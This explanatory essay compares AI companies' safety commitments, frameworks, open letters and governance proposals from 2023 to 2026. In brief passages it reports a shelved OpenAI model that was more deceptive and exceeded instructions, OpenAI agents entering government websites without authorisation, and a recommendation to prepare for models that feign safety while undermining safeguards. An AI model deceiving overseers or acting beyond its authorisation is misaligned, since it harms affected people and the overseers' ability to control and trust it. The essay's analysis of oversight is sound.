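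On 28 September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (NPR, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure*, 2026). The model was more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that it was also more deceptive. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes safeguards for research, staff use and public release, with a review before a model moves to the next stage. OpenAI says there that its stricter requirements are slowing releases. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

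OpenAI's decision to shelve a finished model suggests that people inside the company can stop a release on safety grounds. It is better evidence of this than a published framework, because OpenAI gave something up in a competitive market. It is weaker evidence that the published commitments caused the decision. GPT-6.1 failed on its behaviour, whereas the thresholds in the Preparedness Framework concern capabilities, and Jain's statement as NPR quoted it contains no pass mark. OpenAI also had commercial reasons for caution, since customers do not want an agent that exceeds its instructions and the company had just disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without authorisation. The announcement also came the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI would have held the model back without these pressures.

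### Who can move the threshold

Critics argue that a company is not bound by thresholds it can rewrite. An if-then commitment matters most when a model crosses a threshold and the safeguards are expensive or unfinished, which is also when the company has the most reason to move the threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that after Anthropic rewrote its policy in February, many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. Some concluded that safety commitments from any AI company were worthless.

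Anthropic defends the change by saying that it had always meant to revise the policy, and that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals went ahead, had not arisen. If so, it withdrew the promise before it had to pause alone. Withdrawing the promise is different from breaking it, but people who had relied on it lost much the same assurance. A promise to pause means little if the developer can withdraw it before having to pause.

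The companies reply that fixed thresholds go out of date, and their own records support this. In 2023 Anthropic treated a model's ability to copy itself and operate independently as a trigger for stricter safeguards. A year later it decided that the abilities it had described did not justify those safeguards and should prompt further study instead. It had also promised full tests every three months, but found that this led to rushed work and changed the interval to six months. In August OpenAI told Constantin's outlet and others that its framework, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building.

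Anthropic's revision of its threshold for automated AI research seems reasonable but is hard to judge. One way to cross the threshold is for AI to double the rate of progress. If ordinary progress multiplies the effective computing power behind models by 9 each year, doubling the rate means two years' progress in one, or a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. In July 2026 Anthropic added that a model does not cross the threshold this way if AI merely keeps progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. The change makes sense because the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration. But it also makes the threshold harder to reach, and Anthropic would have to pay for the safeguards.

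The reply justifies changing thresholds, but not letting a company weaken them on its own and with immediate effect. Anthropic's board approves changes after consulting the trust, and the company may publish a new version on the day it takes effect. It could instead promise to give six months' notice of any change that reduces protection, or to keep the old rules for models already in training. Either promise would sometimes force it to follow a pointless rule for a while. Laws in California and the EU now limit some of what companies can do with their frameworks, and in May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to match those laws (OpenAI, 2026). Its practices that go beyond the law remain in its Preparedness Framework, which it is rewriting.

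## Lists that AI companies have agreed to

A company can change its own safety framework alone, but it can't as easily rewrite a list that several companies have accepted jointly. Outsiders can also hold all of those companies to the same wording. Companies and governments have produced at least six such lists since 2023. Companies have accepted them in ways that range from signing a text to sending a representative to the talks.

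### The lists of 2023 and 2024

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI, according to The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*. In the full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, the companies undertake to:

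1. test new models with their own staff and outside experts, for example for help with weapons, hacking ability and bias;
2. share information about risks with one another and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights from thieves and disloyal employees;
4. reward outsiders who report flaws;
5. develop ways for users to recognise AI-generated sound and images;
6. publish reports on what significant new models can do, where they fail and what they are suitable for;
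7. prioritise research on risks to society, including bias and loss of privacy;
8. develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Some of these commitments are fairly specific. A company must protect model weights by limiting access to people whose jobs require it and running a programme to detect insider threats. It must also establish or join a forum for sharing information, and four of the companies founded one within five days. The last two commitments are broad enough that almost any company with a research department could say it was keeping them.

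The commitments about particular models have an unclear scope. They cover only models more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier", and the examples of that frontier include GPT-4 and Claude 2. If "current" means July 2023, the duties to test and report would now cover many small, cheap models. If it means the day of release, a company that never releases a model more powerful than the best existing one would have no such duties.

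In October 2023 the governments of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, issued the Hiroshima code of conduct. It is for organisations that develop advanced AI, but no company signed it. Since 2025 companies have been able to report to the OECD on how they apply it. Its eleven headings cover most of the subjects on the White House list and add incident reporting, protection of personal data and intellectual property, and work on international technical standards. Under the code, organisations should also not develop or deploy AI in ways that undermine democratic values, facilitate terrorism or enable criminal misuse.

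The code has no deadlines or pass marks. Many of its provisions apply only "where appropriate" or "where technically feasible", and organisations are to follow all of them in a way "commensurate to the risks". A company that judges its own risks to be small can therefore do little and still claim to follow the code.

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The companies included Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral AI of France, the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu.ai of China. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model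 if it could not keep the model's risk below those thresholds.

This was an advance on the 2023 list, because anyone could check in February 2025 whether a company had published a framework. But the companies set their own thresholds for intolerable risk. One could set its threshold at a one-in-ten yearly chance of a deadly attack and another at one in ten thousand, and both would have kept their promise. The companies also agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders help to assess their risks and their adherence to the framework, so a company could comply by saying that outsiders play no part.

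### The Paris declaration of November 2026

On 9 November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted talks on the safety of advanced models. Governments have published the resulting text under different titles: the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) and the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The wording also differs slightly. For instance, the French and Dutch versions include "verification" among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian version does not.

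The Canadian version names ten companies that signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Six countries also signed. Governments, researchers and developers agree to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to share information about serious incidents. They also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. These steps would let outsiders compare companies, but the text gives no date for them.

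In the part addressed to developers, the verbs affect how much is required. Developers "commit" to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to have a way of shutting models down, including during training and internal use. They only "acknowledge" the risk that people will remove a model's safeguards, and they "recognize the importance" of monitoring new capabilities in real time, which doesn't require them to do any monitoring.

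The promise about outside evaluation is the most heavily qualified. Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that has never let an outsider test its models could argue that it was following its existing practice. Elsewhere, all the signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, with independent evaluation. This commitment is much stronger, but it has little effect where national authorities have not set any standards.

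*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the signatories agreed on no shared risk limits, and reports a complaint from the French safety group CeSIA that the text is too weak. The Seoul commitments were stronger on risk limits because they required each company to set its own.

### The status of the Dumfries House Principles

In September 2026 King Charles III met AI executives at Dumfries House, an estate in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that runs discussions on international affairs, then held confidential talks on a text and published ten principles on 4 December. *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) and other news reports set them out. Under these principles, AI should serve people and the environment, and be safe, honest and transparent by design. Power over it should not go unaccountable,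 and people should remain accountable where the stakes are highest. Its benefits and burdens should be shared fairly, and it should lead to more fulfilling work and better access to education. Developers should be prudent at the frontier, and the principles apply to the physical world as well as the digital one. A company could not keep or break the remaining principle, that AI is "an essential engine of human progress".

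Press reports disagree about whether the companies accepted the principles. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, cites the BBC for a list of "signatories" that includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft. The New Statesman, a Ghanaian newspaper, likewise reports in *Tech leaders agree to Dumfries House Principles for AI development* (2026) that companies "agreed" to the principles. But a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), says only that the guidelines were "developed with" the companies.

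The publisher's announcement, the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), supports the weaker description. It says that "participants from" Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and other companies contributed to the principles, and it names no signatories. In *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published* (D'Cruz, 2026), the King's Foundation, which is based at Dumfries House, thanks those who attended the summit and "contributed to" the principles' development. Neither organisation says that any company has committed to following the principles.

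A company can help draft principles without committing to them. OpenAI's George Osborne said in the announcement that "we welcome" the principles, so a critic could fairly accuse OpenAI of inconsistency if it ignored them. That accusation would be weaker against a company that only sent someone to the talks. Unless the companies publish signatures, it is safer to treat the text as principles they helped write.

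Parts of it are more specific than the headings. According to Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026), which relies on a report by Politico, each principle comes with practical implications. One is a right to appeal to a human against major decisions that involve AI, in areas such as health, justice, education and security. This partly specifies human accountability, because it identifies who should have the right and in which areas. It is unclear who must provide the appeal. If a hospital uses OpenAI's model to decide which patients to treat first, the duty could fall on the hospital, on OpenAI or on both.

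### The six lists by subject

The table includes the White House accord of September 2026, as Duball and others reported it. A dash means the subject is missing from the text or, for the accord and the Dumfries principles, from the headings and published accounts.

| List | Testing before release | External audit | Security of model weights | Incident reporting | Limits on use | Fairness and privacy | Environment | Human control |
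|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | Internal and external tests of major new models | Outside experts help test; no audit | Restricted access; detection of insider threats | General sharing of information on risks | Companies publish unsuitable uses | Research; reports on bias | AI to help with climate change | Tests for self-copying |
| Hiroshima code, 2023 | Internal and independent tests | Outside testing; no audit | Security controls, which may cover weights | Companies work towards reporting incidents | No support for terrorism or crime | Measures against bias; data protection | AI to help with climate change | General call for "human-centricity" |
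| Seoul, 2024 | Risk assessment against the company's own thresholds | Companies explain outsiders' role, "if at all" | Strong controls on unreleased weights | General sharing of information | Companies publish unsuitable uses | Research on "societal risks" | — | — |
| White House accord, 2026 | Monitoring in training and deployment | Independent auditor assesses controls | — | — | — | — | — | Models must not break into other systems |
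| Paris, 2026 | Common framework, still to be built | Independent evaluation "where appropriate" | — | Companies and governments share alerts | Focus on dangerous misuse; no bans | — | — | Means of shutting models down |
| Dumfries, 2026 | "Prudence at the frontier" | — | — | — | Protection of children and vulnerable adults from manipulation | Fair sharing of benefits and burdens | AI must serve the environment; warning about data centres | Human accountability; appeal to a person |

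The lists written specifically for frontier developers now contain very little about fairness or privacy, which were among the most common themes in the 2019 count. In the 2023 White House list, the companies promised research on societal risks, "including on avoiding harmful bias and discrimination, and protecting privacy". The 2024 Seoul text repeats much of that list under the heading of current best practice, but its promise of research on societal risks doesn't mention bias, discrimination or privacy.

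This may be because the Seoul summit concentrated on severe dangers, and many countries already have laws on discrimination and personal data. Sixteen companies from several continents might also have struggled to agree on what counts as harmful bias. The Dumfries principles do include fairness, but there it concerns how society shares the benefits and burdens of AI. A company could do well by that standard and still sell a tool that misjudges one group of defendants more often than another.

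The entries on the environment also address different things. In 2023 the White House and the G7 both treated climate change as a problem AI could help solve. The Dumfries text also covers damage caused by AI. According to Thesis9, the text warns that data centres may not be environmentally or politically sustainable if companies harm the environment or build them without involving local communities.

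The commitment to human control has become more specific in one respect, since a developer that signed in Paris needs some means of shutting down its models. The Dumfries heading about high stakes refers to human accountability, which is different from control. If a computer refuses a loan overnight, a bank manager can be accountable for the decision without having controlled it. ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), an Associated Press report, goes further than the heading by describing the principles as stating that humans must always be in control.

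### Model weights in the 2023 commitments

The 2023 companies agreed on how to guard model weights before release, but not on when to release them. Ee and O'Brien point out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies differed substantially on open release. Meta let people freely download and modify some of its most advanced models, while most of the others were more reluctant. Supporters of open release argued that it made developers more accountable and let many people look for safety problems. Opponents worried that it would help malicious users. Both sides also had commercial motives.

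The companies promised that model weights would be released "only when intended", wording that suited all of them. Meta could guard a model's weights until launch day and then publish them, and Anthropic could keep its weights private indefinitely. The promise offers some protection against theft but none against misuse of a model that the company chose to release.

If the White House had instead proposed that no company publish the weights of a model that could help an amateur build a biological weapon, the companies would have had to agree on a test for that ability and on who would run it. Meta might have refused to sign. Nobody has published the negotiating drafts, so it isn't known whether anyone proposed such a rule. Ee and O'Brien found the lack of consensus unsurprising given the companies' different practices.

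A more precise commitment could still have let the companies keep different policies. Each could have promised to publish its own criteria for releasing weights and to explain how each release met them. Outsiders could have checked whether the companies kept this promise, and Meta and Anthropic could both have accepted it. The Seoul commitments later took this approach to risk thresholds, with the drawback that companies could choose very different ones.

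Ee and O'Brien identify a second gap, which has less to do with openness. The companies did not say how test results would affect a decision to release a model, or even whether senior managers had to see the results. A company could find a serious flaw, release the model anyway and still have kept its promise to test. The 2023 text describes safety evaluation as "an open area of scientific inquiry", which is a good reason not to set a pass mark. But it does not explain why companies weren't required to show the results to senior managers, since that needs no new science.

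Three years later, the companies in Paris had still not settled whether developers should publish model weights. The declaration mentions both the danger of people removing safeguards and "preserving the benefits of open-weight development". Its signatories include Mistral AI, which publishes weights, Hugging Face, which hosts them, and Anthropic, which keeps its own private. The strongest promise in the declaration requires developers to be able to shut down model operations, but only those "within their control". Once a company has published a model's weights, it does not control the copies running on other people's computers, so the promise does not cover them.

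### What the Dumfries text leaves out

The Dumfries principles cover more of social life than any of the other lists, and developers would find them the hardest to break. The Ditchley Foundation says the aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system". It acknowledges that the principles cannot "resolve every important philosophical and ethical question", such as what AI might ultimately become and how people would see themselves if they were no longer the only source of advanced intelligence.

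The second omission probably matters little for now. The New Statesman quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who took part in the September meeting, as saying that people should build AI as a tool and not as a "fully autonomous, or conscious entity". Other participants may disagree with him about what AI should become, but they can still agree that a patient should be able to appeal to a human being.

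Leaving out regulation matters more, because regulation could supply someone to check on the companies and a consequence if they fall short, and the text has neither. People who welcomed the principles also had different priorities on regulation. Hassabis told Reuters that he valued the initiative because it "looks beyond regulation" to deeper questions about values. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who heads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, also welcomed it, but told the BBC that companies cannot go on acting as though they alone decide what happens. If the text had called for licences or fines, the participants would have had to take a position on regulation.

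The foundation presents the principles as values and limits for judging later choices, so it is fair for them to be general. John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, said in the announcement that engineers must now turn them into practice. That would include being clear about who is accountable at each stage of a system's life. ABC News reports that the King wants "more rapid and practical implementation". But no company has said publicly which of the ten principles it will turn into a commitment, or by when.

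The two cases suggest that drafters often get wide acceptance by leaving out the points on which the parties differ. But the number of parties does not determine how vague the result will be. Sixteen companies in Seoul accepted a deadline, while the ten in Paris did not. The Seoul companies could agree on a deadline for publishing because each could decide most of what its framework would contain. The White House accord covers few subjects, and its six signatories have since accepted dates. Drafters can therefore get some precision by narrowing the subject or by letting each company decide the difficult part for itself.

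### Who stayed out

Four of the lists name the companies that support them: the two White House texts, the Seoul commitments and the Paris declaration. Only Anthropic and OpenAI accepted all four, and people from both also took part in the Dumfries talks. Microsoft and Amazon joined in 2023 and 2024 but were not among the six companies that signed the 2026 accord. Zhipu.ai was the only Chinese company among the original sixteen in Seoul. There is no public list of who accepted the Dumfries principles, so nobody can be said to have refused them.

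The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris text, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Their reasons are unclear. Google and Meta had signed the White House accord less than six weeks earlier, so they were not opposed to every joint commitment. The Paris signatories call for a clear regulatory framework and accept oversight by national authorities, whereas the accord leaves the companies to police themselves. This difference might explain the American government's absence, since Duball reports that President Trump continued to oppose federal legislation. It is a weaker explanation for Google and Meta, since OpenAI and Anthropic signed both texts.

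Some absences may only reflect timing, since the Canadian version of the declaration describes the statement as still open to new endorsements. The Dutch version, published a day after the signing, lists Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, which are missing from the Canadian version, but omits Sakana AI.

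## Lists that have been proposed but not adopted

AI companies choose which lists of commitments they accept, so the accepted lists are a poor guide to what other people want from the companies. Researchers, campaigners, company employees and even some chief executives have asked for more, and much of what they want would need a law.

### The 2023 expert survey

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of experts on what companies should do if they aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The survey ran in April and May 2023, before the White House had obtained its first voluntary commitments. Of the 92 experts invited, 51 replied, about half of them from AI companies. They rated up to 50 statements from −2 ("strongly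 disagree") to 2 ("strongly agree").

The average score was 1.39, and a majority agreed with 49 of the 50 statements. Seven practices had the support of 98% of respondents:

- assessing a model's risks before release;
- testing it for dangerous capabilities;
- having third parties audit it;
- red teaming;
- restricting unsafe uses;
- monitoring how people use it;
- reviewing research for possible harms before publishing it.

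Notifying other AI companies before releasing a powerful model had the lowest average, 0.4, with only about 42% in support. The next lowest were not releasing models much more capable than any existing one (0.6), scrutiny by other companies (0.7), and notifying governments and affected people before a release (0.9 each). Four of these five would have a company disclose something to rivals, governments or people the model affects, who might object.

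Respondents from AI companies liked the list as a whole better than academics and civil society did. But they were less supportive of pausing development when tests find dangerous capabilities (an average of 1.4, against 1.9 for everyone else) and of notifying a government before release (0.5, against 1.5 for academics and 1.0 for civil society). Neither difference was statistically significant in such small groups, so they are only weak evidence that company staff resist the practices that would constrain companies most.

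Schuett and colleagues suspect that abstract wording raised agreement, and the statement about pausing shows how it could. According to *Coordinated Pausing*, 93% of respondents thought companies should pause development "if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected". The statement doesn't define "sufficiently", so a respondent thinking of a model that helps amateurs make a known poison could agree with it, and so could one thinking only of a model that can design a new pandemic virus. The researchers did not ask respondents for their reasons, and most of the people they invited already worked on AGI safety and governance.

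The survey is now mainly of historical interest. In 2023 the researchers found no public sign that the companies had board risk committees or internal audit teams, and the White House accord of 2026 calls for something close to both. The open letters and company proposals of 2026 are more recent evidence of what people want, but they are cruder because people who disagree with a letter don't sign it.

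### The AI Lab Watch list

AI Lab Watch, the site that tracks companies' safety practices, goes further than the survey in *What AI companies should do*. The list is for a responsible company acting alone, and its author thinks the gain in safety would be worth the loss of competitiveness. Such a company should:

1. be able to protect its model weights and code, at about three months' notice, against the most capable states;
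2. prepare for models that act safe while secretly undermining safety measures, and check that its safeguards would hold against one;
3. test models for dangerous capabilities before release, publish the results, and offer dangerous models only through its own servers;
4. by the time AI can triple the speed of research, show its risk assessments and release plans to outside auditors, who publish their conclusions;
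5. prepare a plan for what to do once it has built AI that can replace top scientists;
6. share its safety research and give outside safety researchers deeper access to released models;
7. inform policymakers about capabilities and risks, and not get in the way of good policy;
8. let staff discuss their views on AI risk publicly;
9. describe the worst plausible outcome and state how likely it thinks this is;
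10. decide in advance which warning signs will trigger which safeguards.

The author calls the list incomplete and admits that some actions are "not fully specified", since they amount to doing good things in some area or avoiding some risk. Under item 7, for example, a company that lobbied against a safety bill could say that the bill was bad policy. Item 9 is much easier to check, because the company either publishes a probability or doesn't.

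As an example of a reasonable maximum for item 1, the author suggests spending $10 billion to set up the extreme security and $10 billion a year to run it, and accepting a 75% slowdown in research. Outsiders would struggle to check whether a company was ready to do this, so the author proposes that the company publicly explain and justify its main security goals, and perhaps publish summaries by the specialists it hires to attack its systems.

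AI Lab Watch also expresses doubts about two of its items. Outside accountability may achieve little if only one company accepts it, and preventing misuse may not be worthwhile for a company acting alone, because some misuse has good indirect effects. The survey's respondents were far more confident about these areas, with 98% in favour of third-party audits and of restrictions on unsafe use. Part of the gap arises because respondents judged what companies in general should do, while AI Lab Watch considers what one company should do when its rivals might not do the same.

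### Four open letters

Four groups published open letters about AI governance between July and October 2026. Pielemeier (2026), in *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches*, compares them.

| Letter | Organisers | Signatories | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" (July) | Employees of frontier developers, with help from two nonprofits | 1,386 employees of frontier developers | An international effort to create the means of controlling the pace of AI development |
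| "Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators" (September) | AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluators | More than 200 academics, campaigners and evaluators | Independent evaluators inside every frontier developer |
| "Trust Needs Evidence" (October) | Researchers at two think tanks, the Brookings Institution and the Council on Foreign Relations | 141 academics, campaigners, company staff and officials | Independent evaluation, with shared standards that make results comparable between countries |
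| "Centering Human Rights in AI Governance" (October) | MAP-AI, a project on wider participation in AI governance | 84 academics, civil society groups and technical experts, mostly from the Global South | AI rules based on international human rights law |

Pielemeier directs the Global Network Initiative (GNI), which runs MAP-AI jointly with a research centre in Delhi, and discloses this. The connection hardly affects the signature counts, but it matters more for the conclusion that the field lacks coordination, because much of GNI's work is bringing different groups together.

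The signatories of **"Pacing the Frontier"** ask the US government for technical and governance tools to steer the pace of automated AI development, but do not call for a stop or a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They argue that no single company or country can slow down alone. They include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the letter as companies, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Neither company took on a duty, because the letter is a request for government action.

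**"Minimum Conditions"** asks much more of the companies themselves. It followed public calls for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within a company with access like that of its own staff. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions:

- The evaluator is independent. No frontier developer owns or governs it, it does no other significant business with one, and its pay does not depend on what it finds.
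- The company brings in several evaluators with different expertise, and lets them report where they disagree with one another and with its staff.
- Evaluators can speak directly to the board and publish their methods, findings and terms of access. The company may redact material only for a limited time and for listed reasons, such as security or privacy.
- The company may not retaliate against evaluators for unwelcome findings, and the way they are funded must give them confidence that their money will continue.
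- Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff. Customers' sensitive data is an exception.

A company could meet the White House accord's December deadline by hiring an auditor that satisfied none of these conditions. Someone could check several of them from ownership records and the evaluator's contract, but others are looser. The letter does not state, for instance, how long redactions may last or who decides whether an evaluator's methods were "reasonable".

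It also leaves open who should pay evaluators. Under a ban on pay that depends on the findings, a company can still choose its evaluator and replace it the next year. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators, because companies now evaluate themselves or select their evaluators. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

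**"Trust Needs Evidence"** overlaps most with "Minimum Conditions", but puts more weight on comparing results across borders. If evaluators in two countries use different tests, a good result in one is weak evidence of how the model would have done in the other. The month before the letter appeared, Brookings had asked in *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) how to ensure that evaluators produce useful results once companies give them access.

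MAP-AI's ***Centering human rights in AI governance*** (2026) has the widest scope. It welcomes the concerns of company leaders and employees, but says these should not displace attention to harms that researchers and journalists have documented for years. Its examples are biased outputs, the exploitation of data workers, environmental damage from new infrastructure, surveillance, and military uses that break international humanitarian law. It asks leading AI companies to commit to the United Nations' principles on business and human rights, the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, and GNI's own principles, or to apply them more fully if they already have.

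Pielemeier finds that all four letters respond to the speed of AI progress and treat independent oversight as essential, and that three call for shared standards. But the agreement on oversight is limited. The employees want governments to have time to strengthen it, the evaluators want access to companies' systems and staff, and MAP-AI wants people outside the companies to be deeply involved in writing the rules. A company could meet all five of the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions for evaluators' access without doing anything about data workers' pay. Few people signed more than one letter, which must be partly because only employees could sign "Pacing the Frontier", so the small overlap is weak evidence that the groups disagree.

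### Proposals from company leaders and Bill Gates

In a September essay, Amodei called for embedded evaluators, joint efforts by democratic governments and industry to govern the pace of AI, and coordination with China on safety. A sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits, and pacing of the frontier. The speed limits are meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself without human guidance. Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a minimum, so that US states can go further in most areas.

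*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes some steps Anthropic has taken without waiting for a law. Evaluators now work inside the company. After training each model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to make future models more capable. It also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure model weights and improve alignment.

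The 14-day wait is close to an operational commitment because it specifies who must do what and for how long. But Anthropic calls it experimental and decides which models advance the frontier, and outsiders cannot see when training ends or when researchers start using the model. The embedded evaluators could check those dates for outsiders if their access extends that far and they are free to publish what they find. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's arrangement with them will provide meaningful oversight. The six-week delay is an action already taken and includes no commitment about models after the next one. Amodei calls it "very substantial" in a race where American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

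OpenAI's main proposal, for shared safety thresholds, depends on other companies accepting them or a government imposing them. In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus that progress may soon make a slowdown necessary, but that no company can risk slowing down alone.

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) argues for mandatory government testing of models at the "true frontier" before release. It also says governments should set limits on autonomous AI research that become stricter as risk grows, and pass laws letting them restrict access to computing power if other capabilities become too dangerous. It recommends that providers of computing power check who their customers are and that companies report critical incidents.

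Microsoft also wants each AI agent to have its own identity, an accountable owner and only the permissions its task requires. It says high-risk systems should have an "externally controlled safety brake" that can pause or shut them down. In context, "externally" seems to mean from outside the model, not from outside the company, which would be a much stronger requirement. On that reading, a company could comply even if nobody else had the power to stop its systems.

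Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates published *My open letter to Congress about AI* in December, with seven steps for lawmakers to take from January. They include a single executive-branch body to align federal AI policy, safety evaluations before advanced models are released, and safeguards for children who use chatbots (EconoTimes, *Bill Gates Puts AI at Center of Next Congress’ First 100 Days*, 2026). Gates also urges Congress to favour hiring people (Stan, *Bill Gates wants Congress to vet AI models and favour hiring people*, 2026) and to prepare for job losses on the scale of the Great Depression (Fried, *Bill Gates wants new Congress to make AI a top priority*, 2026).

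The table separates what these authors have undertaken from what they could do alone and what depends on others.

| Author | Already undertaken | Possible without a law | Needs a law or a joint agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, for Anthropic | Embedded evaluators; 14-day wait | A fixed minimum delay for every future frontier model | The same duties for rivals; speed limits across the industry |
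| OpenAI | Nothing in the proposal for shared thresholds | Publishing thresholds and applying them to itself | Thresholds for every developer |
| Microsoft | Work on testing, misuse and resilience, which it describes beside its demands | Identities and owners for its own agents; safety brakes; checks on its own customers | Mandatory government tests; limits on autonomous research; power to restrict computing |
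| Gates | Nothing | Nothing, since he does not run an AI developer | All seven steps |

Most of the demands fall in the last column. They are still worth considering, since a company cannot oblige its rivals to submit to government tests. But a company that calls for a law doesn't have to change what it does until the law passes, so the middle column is a better test of how much it wants the result. For example, Microsoft could promise that from July it will release frontier models only after a government institute has tested them, provided an institute is willing to do so.

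### Where the demands agree and where they conflict

The most common demand is for someone other than the developer to test the most capable models. This was among the most popular items in the 2023 survey, and it appears in the AI Lab Watch list, two of the open letters, Amodei's outline and Microsoft's proposal. Gates wants Congress to have models vetted before release. "Pacing the Frontier" calls for stronger oversight but doesn't specify what kind. There is less agreement on who should do the testing. Microsoft wants governments to test the most advanced models, the AI Evaluator Forum wants several independent organisations inside each company, and the Federation of American Scientists doesn't want companies to pick their own evaluators.

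Security and incident reporting also have wide support, though they appear on fewer lists. The survey's respondents favoured both. AI Lab Watch puts security first, and Microsoft wants a legal duty to report defined critical incidents.

Some lists include demands about work, but these concern different workers. Gates is worried about people whom AI may replace, while MAP-AI is concerned with people who label and check data for AI companies. A developer could treat its data workers well while its products eliminated other people's jobs. The American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA support *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a call to keep humans in charge of AI, as do religious groups and safety campaigners such as Pause AI.

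The environment and human rights come up mostly in statements by civil society, especially from the Global South. In July, the *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance, 2026) called for AI development that respects human rights and "planetary boundaries", the limits of what the Earth's natural systems can bear. Neither the AI Lab Watch list nor "Minimum Conditions" mentions the environment.

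Those two texts and MAP-AI's main recommendations contain no demands on behalf of AI systems themselves. Some philosophers and researchers think future systems might have interests that developers should respect. If they did, AI Lab Watch's recommendation to test how models behave in simulated escapes could conflict with those interests.

The proposals conflict most clearly over whether to halt AI development. More than 60 civil society organisations and experts want a worldwide halt, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. Amodei considers a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the benefits are large, though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it believed AI could not be built safely. No law could satisfy both sides, but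 both could support the work that "Pacing the Frontier" asks for, because a moratorium and a slowdown would both require ways to detect who was still training large models.

The demands also conflict over institutions. MAP-AI opposes a comprehensive treaty with a single global regulator and prefers several overlapping initiatives. A worldwide moratorium probably could not last without at least a narrow treaty and someone to enforce it. MAP-AI also warns against bypassing open, democratic lawmaking in the name of urgency, whereas Gates wants Congress to act within its first 100 days. Congress could hold public hearings in that time, but it probably could not consult many of the people abroad whom American models affect.

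Under AI Lab Watch's plan for AGI, the US government would keep the most powerful models within allied projects that have excellent security. That is hard to reconcile with the July statement's goal of having the Global South lead in shaping AI. Wider access to the models would spread their benefits and power, but would also create more opportunities to steal or misuse them.

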